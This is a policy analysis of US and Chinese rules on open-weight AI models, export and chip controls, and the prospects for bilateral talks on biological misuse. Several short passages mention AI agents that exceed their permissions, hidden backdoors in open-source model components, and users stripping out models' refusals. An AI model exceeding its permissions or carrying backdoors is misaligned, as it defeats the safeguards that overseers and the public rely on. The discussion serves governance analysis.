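At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that he also warned in the speech about how AI was advancing. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before and put the full weights online ten days later.

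China supports open models partly because it is short of computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors China had only 5% of America's computing power and was about two years behind. That is one executive's estimate, but spending figures also suggest a gap. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese rivals invested less than $40 billion. When a Chinese laboratory publishes its weights, developers around the world help improve the model, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it directly.

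The Chinese government also counts independence from suppliers as a security benefit, especially for ministries, banks and army units that handle classified data. A Chinese closed model would keep the data in the country, but its users would still depend on the company that ran it. Beijing could therefore see a ban on publishing weights as a loss of security, even if the ban reduced misuse.

Open models also win influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body through which China offers developing countries access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept the accompanying technical standards and rules too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". The American Action Plan is based on much the same hope for American models.

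Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons for opening or closing their models. An executive at Zhipu said that its flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's success changed the company's mind. He added that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API". ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept its Qwen 3 Max model closed to sell access to it. If selling access becomes more profitable, Chinese companies may release fewer open models even without a government order.

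### The risks Beijing names

China's most detailed official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 produces under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The framework warned that open-source models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" and that extremists and terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

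On open models, the committee said only that developers should better assess how flaws spread from a base model to its derivatives, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. On weapons, it told developers to exclude sensitive material from training data. This second proposal is more useful for open models, because the effects of data filtering at least partly last after a model's weights are published.

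TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese official describes the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, conceded in the same report that China urgently needed more regular professional testing. He named contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. If that testing capacity is missing, an agreement that relied on Chinese regulators to check models would need time and money to become effective.

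Both versions are guidance, but guidance from TC260 can quickly become firm rules. Within four months of the first framework's release in 2024, the committee drafted a plan of standards to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* points out that the regulator has not rushed to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and has instead used TC260 to keep its influence.

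Other parts of the Chinese state have mentioned biological and chemical dangers. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported in September that the internet regulator had flagged risks involving AI and biology. It also describes a central-government white paper that calls for reducing AI's proliferation risks. The paper appears to be the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses.

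These dangers compete with others for the Chinese government's attention, and control of political content has driven most of its binding AI rules so far. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises an article in which the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, listed six AI risks, starting with political rumours and deepfakes. The list, as HK01 reports it, does not include biological weapons. Chen named the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in cyber attacks. He also counted foreign technology controls and "closed-source ecosystems" among the dangers, so part of his complaint is that American AI is too closed.

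Framework 3.0 contains a similar complaint. According to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, one clause treats supply-chain disruption caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent AI safety risk. American negotiators who propose talks on "AI safety risks" should therefore expect their Chinese counterparts to bring up chips, and could avoid some confusion by naming the misuse they want to discuss.

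### Chinese law applies to public services

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a company's duties depend on whether it offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before launch, and afterwards it must manage content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms, whereas American federal officials under the June order see only what a developer chooses to show them.

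The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Zhao, an analyst, says that simply releasing weights "may not clearly count" as providing a service. That reading fits the text, so publishing weights alone probably triggers no clear duty under the Measures, although Chinese regulators interpret their own rules broadly when they want to.

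Most leading Chinese publishers also run chatbots or sell access to their models, so the Measures apply to them for those services. This provides only limited protection against misuse of the open weights, because much of the review concerns politically sensitive content, and a company can satisfy the regulator partly with filters on its own servers, which are not included when it releases the weights.

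Chinese scholars have proposed filling the gap. At a roundtable that the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court convened in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers would register basic, general-purpose open models with the regulator.
- More advanced models would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

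Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. No binding rule in either country goes that far. The tiered approach has not become law, but Cheung and Wang believe it is gaining support, and a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained the idea to the public in July.

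An engineer at Zhipu countered that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for state rivals and mass cyber attacks but much weaker for biology, where a small group might need only a few long conversations with the model, using rented hardware or a compressed version.

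The Chinese government can also restrain companies without a new law. The Commerce Ministry has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. A Chinese company would find a request from the ministry hard to ignore, but outsiders cannot tell what officials asked for or whether the companies complied.

### The same release under both systems

If a young American company trained a powerful general-purpose model and posted the weights on Hugging Face without offering a chatbot or paid access, no federal rule would require it to tell anyone in advance. It could volunteer for the NSA's cyber tests. California would require it to publish basic facts about the model if training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. But a company with no service to sell probably earns less than $500 million a year, so it would not have to report on catastrophic risks unless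 a large parent company's revenue put it over that limit.

A Chinese company doing the same would probably fall outside the Interim Measures. TC260's framework would encourage it to filter its training data and test its model, and officials might contact it. If another company later used the weights to run a public chatbot in China, that company would have to comply with the Measures. If a person in Ohio or Sichuan downloaded the weights and ran the model privately, nobody would have to comply with them.

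| Rule or policy | Binding on developers? | Does publishing weights alone trigger a duty? | Biological danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | No | No | Recognised |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No; developers may volunteer | Not covered |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No legal duty; six companies made promises | No specific legal duty |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Reports required from large companies only |
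| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, for the largest models | Similar to California |
| China's Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | No | No | Recognised |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | Probably not | No specific biological test |

Both systems let a company publish a model without testing it for biological risks. Neither handles derivatives or biological design tools well. The design tools are usually too small to meet California's threshold and may never be offered as a public service in China.

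American and Chinese rules also have different weaknesses. American law gives the public some information about the largest models but gives federal officials no power to demand a test. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. More exactly, no federal rule now covers published weights, though California's law does. The one federal rule that would have required licences for advanced weights exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Chinese officials have more ways to press a company in private, but the public learns little. No Chinese rule for open weights requires a developer to publish safety results, which may be one reason so few do.

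The two countries also classify risks differently, which would complicate a shared rule. Framework 2.0 grades an AI system by its level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. A developer can measure only the first before publishing weights, because the people who download the model will determine the other two. California's computing-power threshold is easier to apply before release, but it is a poor measure of how much information about pathogens a model can provide. A direct test of biological ability would suit open weights better than either approach, but neither government requires one.

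### Where the two positions meet

Both governments want a thriving open-model industry, and both have acknowledged in writing that AI could help people make biological weapons. This is enough common ground for talks about testing before release, but it does not show that either would accept a duty to test. The table's last row is an inference from what each side has rejected or complained about, and a government under pressure after an incident could change its mind.

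| | United States | China | Overlap or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | Innovation, wide use of American open models and a lead over China | Industrial growth, a market for Chinese chips, independence from foreign suppliers and influence in developing countries | Both want open models to flourish; each wants other countries to adopt its own |
| Fears | Advanced cyber attacks, help with pathogens and Chinese leadership in open models | Political instability, American cyber capabilities, technology controls, terrorist misuse and loss of control | Both recognise misuse by non-state actors; American chip controls are a safeguard to one and a threat to the other |
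| Would probably refuse | Mandatory federal licensing of releases, or limits that cost it its lead | Safety terms that lock in an American lead, or dependence on foreign closed models | Each would resist limits that bind its own developers more than the other's |

The two governments also disagree about who should take part in negotiations. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying in September 2026 that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. Beijing would find a bilateral arrangement easier to defend if other countries could join it later.

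## What each country can achieve alone

To misuse an open-weight model, a person needs a developer to train and publish it, a place to get a copy and a computer to run it on. A government acting alone reduces the danger only if it disrupts one of these for people who would do harm. By that test, most of the measures the United States and China took against each other's AI industries in 2026 do little to reduce misuse. They serve other aims, such as protecting official data, keeping an industrial lead or gaining leverage. Those aims may justify the measures, but an adviser should not count the measures as biosecurity.

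### Procurement bans and blacklists

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security signed an order, published on 19 October, telling civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. Agencies must also remove other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, and may not buy new ones. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, reported that the department's concerns include DeepSeek's servers in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data through the company.

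That worry is reasonable for DeepSeek's own app and API, which send whatever a user types to the company. It applies much less to a copy of the weights on an agency's own machine, although such a copy could still write insecure code or contain a hidden backdoor. Neither problem has much bearing on misuse by terrorists or criminals, who do not need a federal computer to run the model. The Associated Press noted that DeepSeek's open models were still widely available in the United States, mostly for free.

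After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some officials wanted to go further and revived earlier attempts at a de facto ban on foreign open models, according to an Axios report cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, but officials who feared the rules would harm innovation blocked them. One of Axios's sources expected slower measures: procurement rules, threats to put companies on the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

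The Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may not export certain American goods without a licence. It restricts what a Chinese company can buy, so it is poorly suited to stopping the company from releasing model weights. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, and the company still published GLM-5.3 twenty months later. Washington has also hesitated to expand the list. In June 2026 the department put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

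On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its separate list of companies that it believes support the Chinese military. Two weeks later Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and barred Chinese government bodies from buying the products of 46 defence contractors and other firms, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a Japanese trade-control bulletin. A defence bill in Congress would extend American restrictions to more Chinese AI companies. A procurement ban governs only what the government and its suppliers use, however many companies it names.

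A rule on hosting would address misuse more directly. If American cloud companies were liable for harm done with the models they offer, they would have a reason to check their customers, watch for dangerous requests and drop models that don't reliably refuse them. This would matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need about 18 of them just to load the model. Few criminal groups own that much equipment, so most would have to rent it.

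But a cloud company sees the requests only if it runs the model itself. A customer who rents bare servers and installs the weights is much harder to monitor, and an American rule would not cover most servers abroad. A group could also settle for a smaller model, since nobody has shown that only the largest models can give dangerous help with biology.

### Chip controls

Chip controls are arguably the most promising way to reduce misuse, because they take effect before a model exists. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ at which California's law begins to apply. With more chips, Chinese companies could presumably train stronger models and publish them sooner.

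Chinese companies commonly get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

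The 750-chip threshold would seriously hamper a company that relied on one rented data centre to train a leading model, but it would hardly affect someone who wanted to fine-tune or run an existing one, which takes far less computing. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and developers typically get about 40% of that. At that rate, 750 chips would need roughly two years to do as much computing as the largest Chinese training runs so far.

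Some restricted technology also gets past the controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of suspected smugglers. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that a senator demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May.

Chinese companies can also increasingly use domestic chips. China Telecom pre-trained its open-weight model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei processors, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, about a tenth of Kimi K3's total. The article cautions that the developer's description is not an independent test of performance. This example shows that China can produce a substantial open model without American chips, but not that it can produce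 a leading one.

Chip controls may have the side effect of making the strongest Chinese models more likely to be open, because a company with too few chips to serve its customers has more reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The controls probably also weaken and delay these top models, and this effect is probably larger for now, though I know of no measurement that settles it.

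### Distillation and Pax Silica

Distillation trains one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. The US government has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling leading American models on a large scale, which Beijing denies. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack yet known, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry bulletin.

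If distillation has helped Chinese laboratories catch up, stopping it would lengthen the open-weight lag and give governments more time to prepare. Closed developers can do much of this themselves by verifying customers and blocking accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions. The benefit for biology is less certain, because a copier can learn little about dangerous pathogens from a closed model that refuses to discuss them, although the model's general reasoning ability may carry over.

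The State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets on the day Homeland Security published the DeepSeek order, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. One was a company founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A court convicted Ding in January, but his conviction was partly overturned in August. Such sanctions may protect American companies' property, but they don't affect models already in circulation.

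Pax Silica, an American-led group launched in December 2025, aims to make technology supply chains less dependent on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect infrastructure such as ports and computer networks. The partners include Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026).

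The group matters to misuse mainly because it could make chip controls harder to evade. Singapore signed the declaration within days of Washington naming it as a country with a high risk of chip diversion, so even members have more to do to prevent diversion. VOA's account mentions no commitment to test models before publication or to supervise companies that host them. Beijing responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

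### American open models as substitutes

American companies could also try to draw users away from Chinese models by publishing better ones. In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with Mistral, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab and others to develop leading open models. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, because wider use of open models can increase demand for its chips (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

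A good American substitute would make it easier for a hospital or a ministry to stop using a Chinese model it did not trust. But the Chinese model would still be available, and an attacker could choose whichever model helps most and refuses least. Publishing another powerful model could even add to the danger. American substitutes would reduce misuse only if customers came to expect their safeguards, so that Chinese developers had to match them. That could happen, but it is uncertain and would take time.

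### What China's draft export catalogue covers

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of China's most powerful models.

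Accounts of the draft differ on which models it covers. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that a model must have been trained on "important data" and also be very large or highly ranked. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) treat training data and model power as separate grounds for control. ChinaTalk also concludes that meeting any one of the three power thresholds is enough. The lawyers' reading is more convincing because, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, the exceptions for important data do not exempt a model from the entry on powerful models. That would be odd if a model had to meet both conditions.

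| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Models offered as services after training on China's "core data" | Export ban |
| Models offered as services after training on "important data" | Licence, with exceptions |
| Core technology of models with at least 10²⁶ training operations, **or** at least 2 trillion parameters, **or** a global top-ten rank | Licence |
| AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, above set performance levels | Export ban |
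| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, above set performance levels | Licence |

"Important data" is a broad legal category for information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. That entry does not cover a model if the data were lawfully available to the public. A model can also be exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training material and the developer met several other conditions, including that the model does not reproduce the data.

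No released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations, but ChinaTalk counts four above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models. The top-ten test could cover many more. The ranking can be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

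None of these thresholds measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A separate entry in the draft would ban exports of techniques for giving pathogens new abilities through genetic modification or repeated growth, but it covers laboratory methods, not AI models.

### Open releases under the draft

The draft would do little to stop a company from publishing weights. It does not cover AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open releases of restricted technology, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences, which let an export go ahead almost as soon as the company reports it. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's explanation. Akin notes that automatic licensing applies to restricted technologies, so it would not help a company export anything on the banned list.

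A company could offer a restricted model to foreign customers through an API or app without an export licence, because the customers never receive the weights. Running the model on the company's own cloud servers abroad would count as an export, but could qualify for an automatic licence. Giving a foreign customer the weights to run would generally require an ordinary licence.

Officials would examine a transfer to one known customer more closely than a release to everyone in the world, although preventing misuse calls for the opposite. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute whom Shivam cites, says it is still unclear what the fast procedure will mean in practice, so Beijing may yet make it stricter.

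One part of the package took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreign owner take control of it. The duty covers deals already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions. Registration is not a licence, and ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is using it to gather information before deciding what to restrict.

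The official triggers for registration do not specifically mention publishing weights, but the form asks about exports made without a contract, which could include open releases. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that a state broadcaster's account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system worked smoothly, but two companies completing registration in less than a week suggests that the procedure is light.

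The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register, but the new bans and licences do not apply.

### Misuse or leverage?

The Commerce Ministry says that the AI controls are meant to keep the technology safe and prevent its misuse. It warns that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use some of the listed technologies to threaten national security and humanity. Its example is AI that writes and modifies malicious code. It does not make the same argument about published language models.

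ChinaTalk sees the catalogue largely as a list of technologies that give China leverage because other countries depend on them. Recent additions include methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) likewise takes the 2025 addition of battery technologies as a sign that China is confident of its lead. Beijing set a precedent for software in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

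Chinese commentators also describe aims beyond preventing misuse. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts say the revised export controls will prevent core technologies from leaving the country, and a Chinese professor says they will stop others from "cherry-picking" the most advanced ones.

Both explanations are partly right. The bans on malicious-code tools and dangerous pathogen techniques fit the ministry's explanation well, but the licences for large models fit the leverage explanation better. A rule meant to prevent misuse would hardly make open publication one of the easiest ways to export a model.

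American negotiators can still use the ministry's statement, because Beijing has now said publicly that misuse by non-state actors can justify controls on AI technology. If the final catalogue keeps automatic licences for open releases, Chinese officials could later make those licences conditional on a biological safety test, though the draft does not require one.

### Banning a model that people already have

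Suppose the United States banned Kimi K3 several months after Moonshot published its weights. American companies would have to stop using it, and Hugging Face and American cloud companies would have to remove it.

| Person or organisation | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| American companies, universities and security teams that obey the law | Lose the model, even for research or defence |
| Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Lose that service and must find another host |
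| People abroad who have no copy | Can still download it from Chinese or other foreign sites |
| People anywhere who have kept a copy | Can still run it, though those in the United States risk punishment |
| Someone planning an attack | Loses some convenient services but can keep or obtain the weights |

A Chinese ban would have a similar result. Moonshot would stop distributing the model, and users in China would lose legal access, but copies in Ohio or Berlin would keep working. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports a Chinese official's figure of more than 10 billion worldwide downloads (not users) of the country's open models by July 2026.

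Unlike an open-weight model, a closed model stays with its developer, so the developer's government can restrict access and later restore it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and by 6 July 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026) had reported that the department had revoked the order.

A US ban on an open-weight model can make the model less convenient to use, discourage casual misuse and reduce what the developer earns from the American market. It also deprives legitimate users of a cheap tool. Once the model has been downloaded worldwide, a ban is unlikely to stop someone who wants to use it to cause an epidemic, because that person could still get a copy and would probably ignore the ban.

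### The best case for acting alone

Unilateral measures are quick and don't require trust. China's registration duty took effect the day the ministries announced it, whereas two rivals can spend years negotiating a definition. The United States can limit the chips it sells without relying on China's reports about its laboratories. If the limits delay the strongest Chinese models by even a few months, defenders have more time to fix software and prepare for outbreaks.

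Better defences at home are the safest investment because they would be worth having even if talks failed. A hospital that can detect and contain an unusual infection is useful whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none. But such defences take time and money to build, and a pathogen released in a country with weak defences can spread to one with strong ones.

Each government could also require its own developers to test powerful models for biological danger before publishing the weights. This would reduce the risk from new models more than anything else a country could do alone. Neither government has made such testing a national requirement, partly because each fears that the other's developers would gain users while its own were still testing. A country that went first would reduce the number of dangerous releases, but an attacker could still download the other country's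 models.

Governments could make their purchasing rules more useful by basing them on test results instead of nationality. The US government could buy only from developers, American or Chinese, that had published credible biological tests, and could ask the same of cloud companies that serve it. Developers that wanted those customers would then have a reason to test. The DeepSeek order offers no incentive to do so, because DeepSeek cannot get back onto federal systems by improving its safeguards.

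Restrictions aimed at the other country can also provoke a response. China's Commerce Ministry said it would take "all necessary measures" over the DeepSeek order and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue instead. That may be mostly rhetoric, but Beijing sometimes follows through, as it did with the June export bans. An adviser should weigh the risk of such a response against the reduction in misuse, which is small for a procurement ban and potentially much larger for chip controls.

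Neither government can order the other country's developers to test their models. Each can make testing a condition of access to its own market, but a developer that earns its money elsewhere can refuse and still put the weights online.

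## Arguments for and against cooperating

Neither government can order the other's developers to test their models, so each would need the other's help to reach them. That help could be modest, such as sharing warnings about incidents or exchanging testing methods. It could also be ambitious, such as each country promising to stop its own companies from publishing models that fail a test for biological risks. Supporters of cooperation often have the modest kind in mind, while critics often have the ambitious kind in mind, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

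### Exposure to the same attackers

Jack Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the biological risks of open models threaten every state. Some Chinese experts agree, including Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for the new talks and names biological misuse as one of two logical starting points.

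The United States and China have worked together on this kind of problem before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points to their agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Neither country could stop the laundering alone, and neither gained from letting it continue.

The counterargument is that a shared danger may not threaten both countries equally, and a government will make sacrifices to reduce it only to the extent that it believes the danger is real. At the Geneva talks in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical. But those concerns were about loss of control, and Chinese official documents have since named biological misuse, so this counterargument is now weaker. The size of the danger is still disputed. Goldsmith compares it to a nuclear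 war but concedes that biological design tools do not yet seem able to produce pathogens dangerous on a large scale. The trials with novices support a much more modest claim about the danger.

A related argument is that everyone's risk depends on the least careful release, because an attacker can choose any published model. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay copied on QOSHE, makes this point about DeepSeek, whose models refused malicious requests far less reliably than American ones in CAISI's tests. If that is typical of Chinese models, Americans would gain more from better safety practices at Chinese developers than from further improvements at American ones.

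The essay cites gene editing as evidence that outside pressure can raise a country's standards. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry and a US Senate resolution proposing cooperation, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of human embryos and set up a national ethics committee. But China gave up very little by restricting embryo editing. Open models earn its companies users and influence, so the same pressure would probably achieve less.

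Developers of open-weight models can also be only so careful, since users can strip out a model's refusals. The argument therefore favours common standards for which models companies publish more than for how firmly those models refuse. It also applies to careless developers in other countries, which is a serious problem for any two-country deal.

### What talks reveal

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends the talks solely because they serve US interests. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her view that the United States needs to keep talking to see where China is going with AI, what has worked and what has failed. She says that without talks, Washington would understand less about Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

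*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times column by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg, makes a gentler version of the argument. She wants "mutual visibility", meaning each side knows what the other fears and what it is doing about it. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who warns that leaders without this knowledge will assume the other side is sacrificing safety to win. That assumption would give each side an excuse to do the same.

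Using talks to look for the other side's weaknesses makes it harder to build confidence. If Chinese officials think the Americans have come for that purpose, they will say less, and they can use the meetings to look for American weaknesses. To build confidence, both sides need to disclose information that the other cannot easily exploit, such as how they test models or which incidents worry them.

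Governments may also know too little to reveal much. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. Beijing has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies and has no central body for AI safety. This is a good reason to expect little from the early meetings, but not to cancel them, because a government that has promised to share information has a new motive to collect it.

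### What an incident would do to open models

If someone used an open-weight model to start an epidemic, governments would probably restrict open models quickly and crudely. The United States and China both want their open-model industries to flourish, so both have a reason to prevent such an attack. Thorbecke makes a similar point about AI in general. She argues that a catastrophe would devastate markets because the world economy depends heavily on the AI boom, and that investors in both countries should press for better safety.

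China has more to lose here, because its leading companies rely more on publishing weights. American companies could switch to closed models, and some might benefit if the public blamed a Chinese model. Both countries still share an interest, but Chinese officials may find this argument more persuasive than American officials do.

Without rules, fear of a backlash will not make companies careful enough. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes a laboratory that weighs its profit from a release against only its own share of the harm. A company that publishes a dangerous model collects the whole profit, while the victims, other developers and the public suffer most of the harm from an attack. Each company can therefore want the industry to avoid a disaster and still publish too early.

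### Beijing's suspicions and its interest in chips

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American initiative involving limits on a capability "as being a trap". On this account, any limit Washington proposes will make Beijing suspect that the real aim is to hold China back. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) similarly argues that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place.

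In October, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, expressed this suspicion, warning that the language of arms control could be used to disguise one-sided constraints and write the present technology gap into international rules. But it also proposed clearly defined arrangements that would apply to both countries, covering incident reporting and tests of AI agents that exceed their permissions.

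It is hard to write terms that affect both countries equally. A rule that covered only open-weight models would formally apply to both, but it would hit Chinese companies harder, because most of the leading American models are closed. Beijing would have some reason to say the rule was designed to disadvantage China. A rule that required all powerful models, open or closed, to be tested for biological risks would be easier to defend.

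Sullivan's experience also shows that the two countries can overcome suspicion. Six months after the disappointing Geneva meeting, their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, neither country had to give up anything it wanted to keep, so the agreement is little evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on a successful industry.

Another worry is that China will use safety talks to seek better chips. In Geneva, its delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Beijing's clearest request before the September 2026 summit was for looser controls, according to *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* in the commentary newsletter Tech Trenches. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, wants "clear-eyed expectations" based on American interests. The Los Angeles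 Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Washington now believes that agreements on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and on cybersecurity under President Obama, left American companies worse off.

Thorbecke says the United States should not trade chip access for promises about risks that cross borders. Washington seems able to refuse such a trade, at least for now. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to chips on 16 November, two days before the leaders gathered in Shenzhen, and the talks still took place. The United States had already relaxed its restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them.

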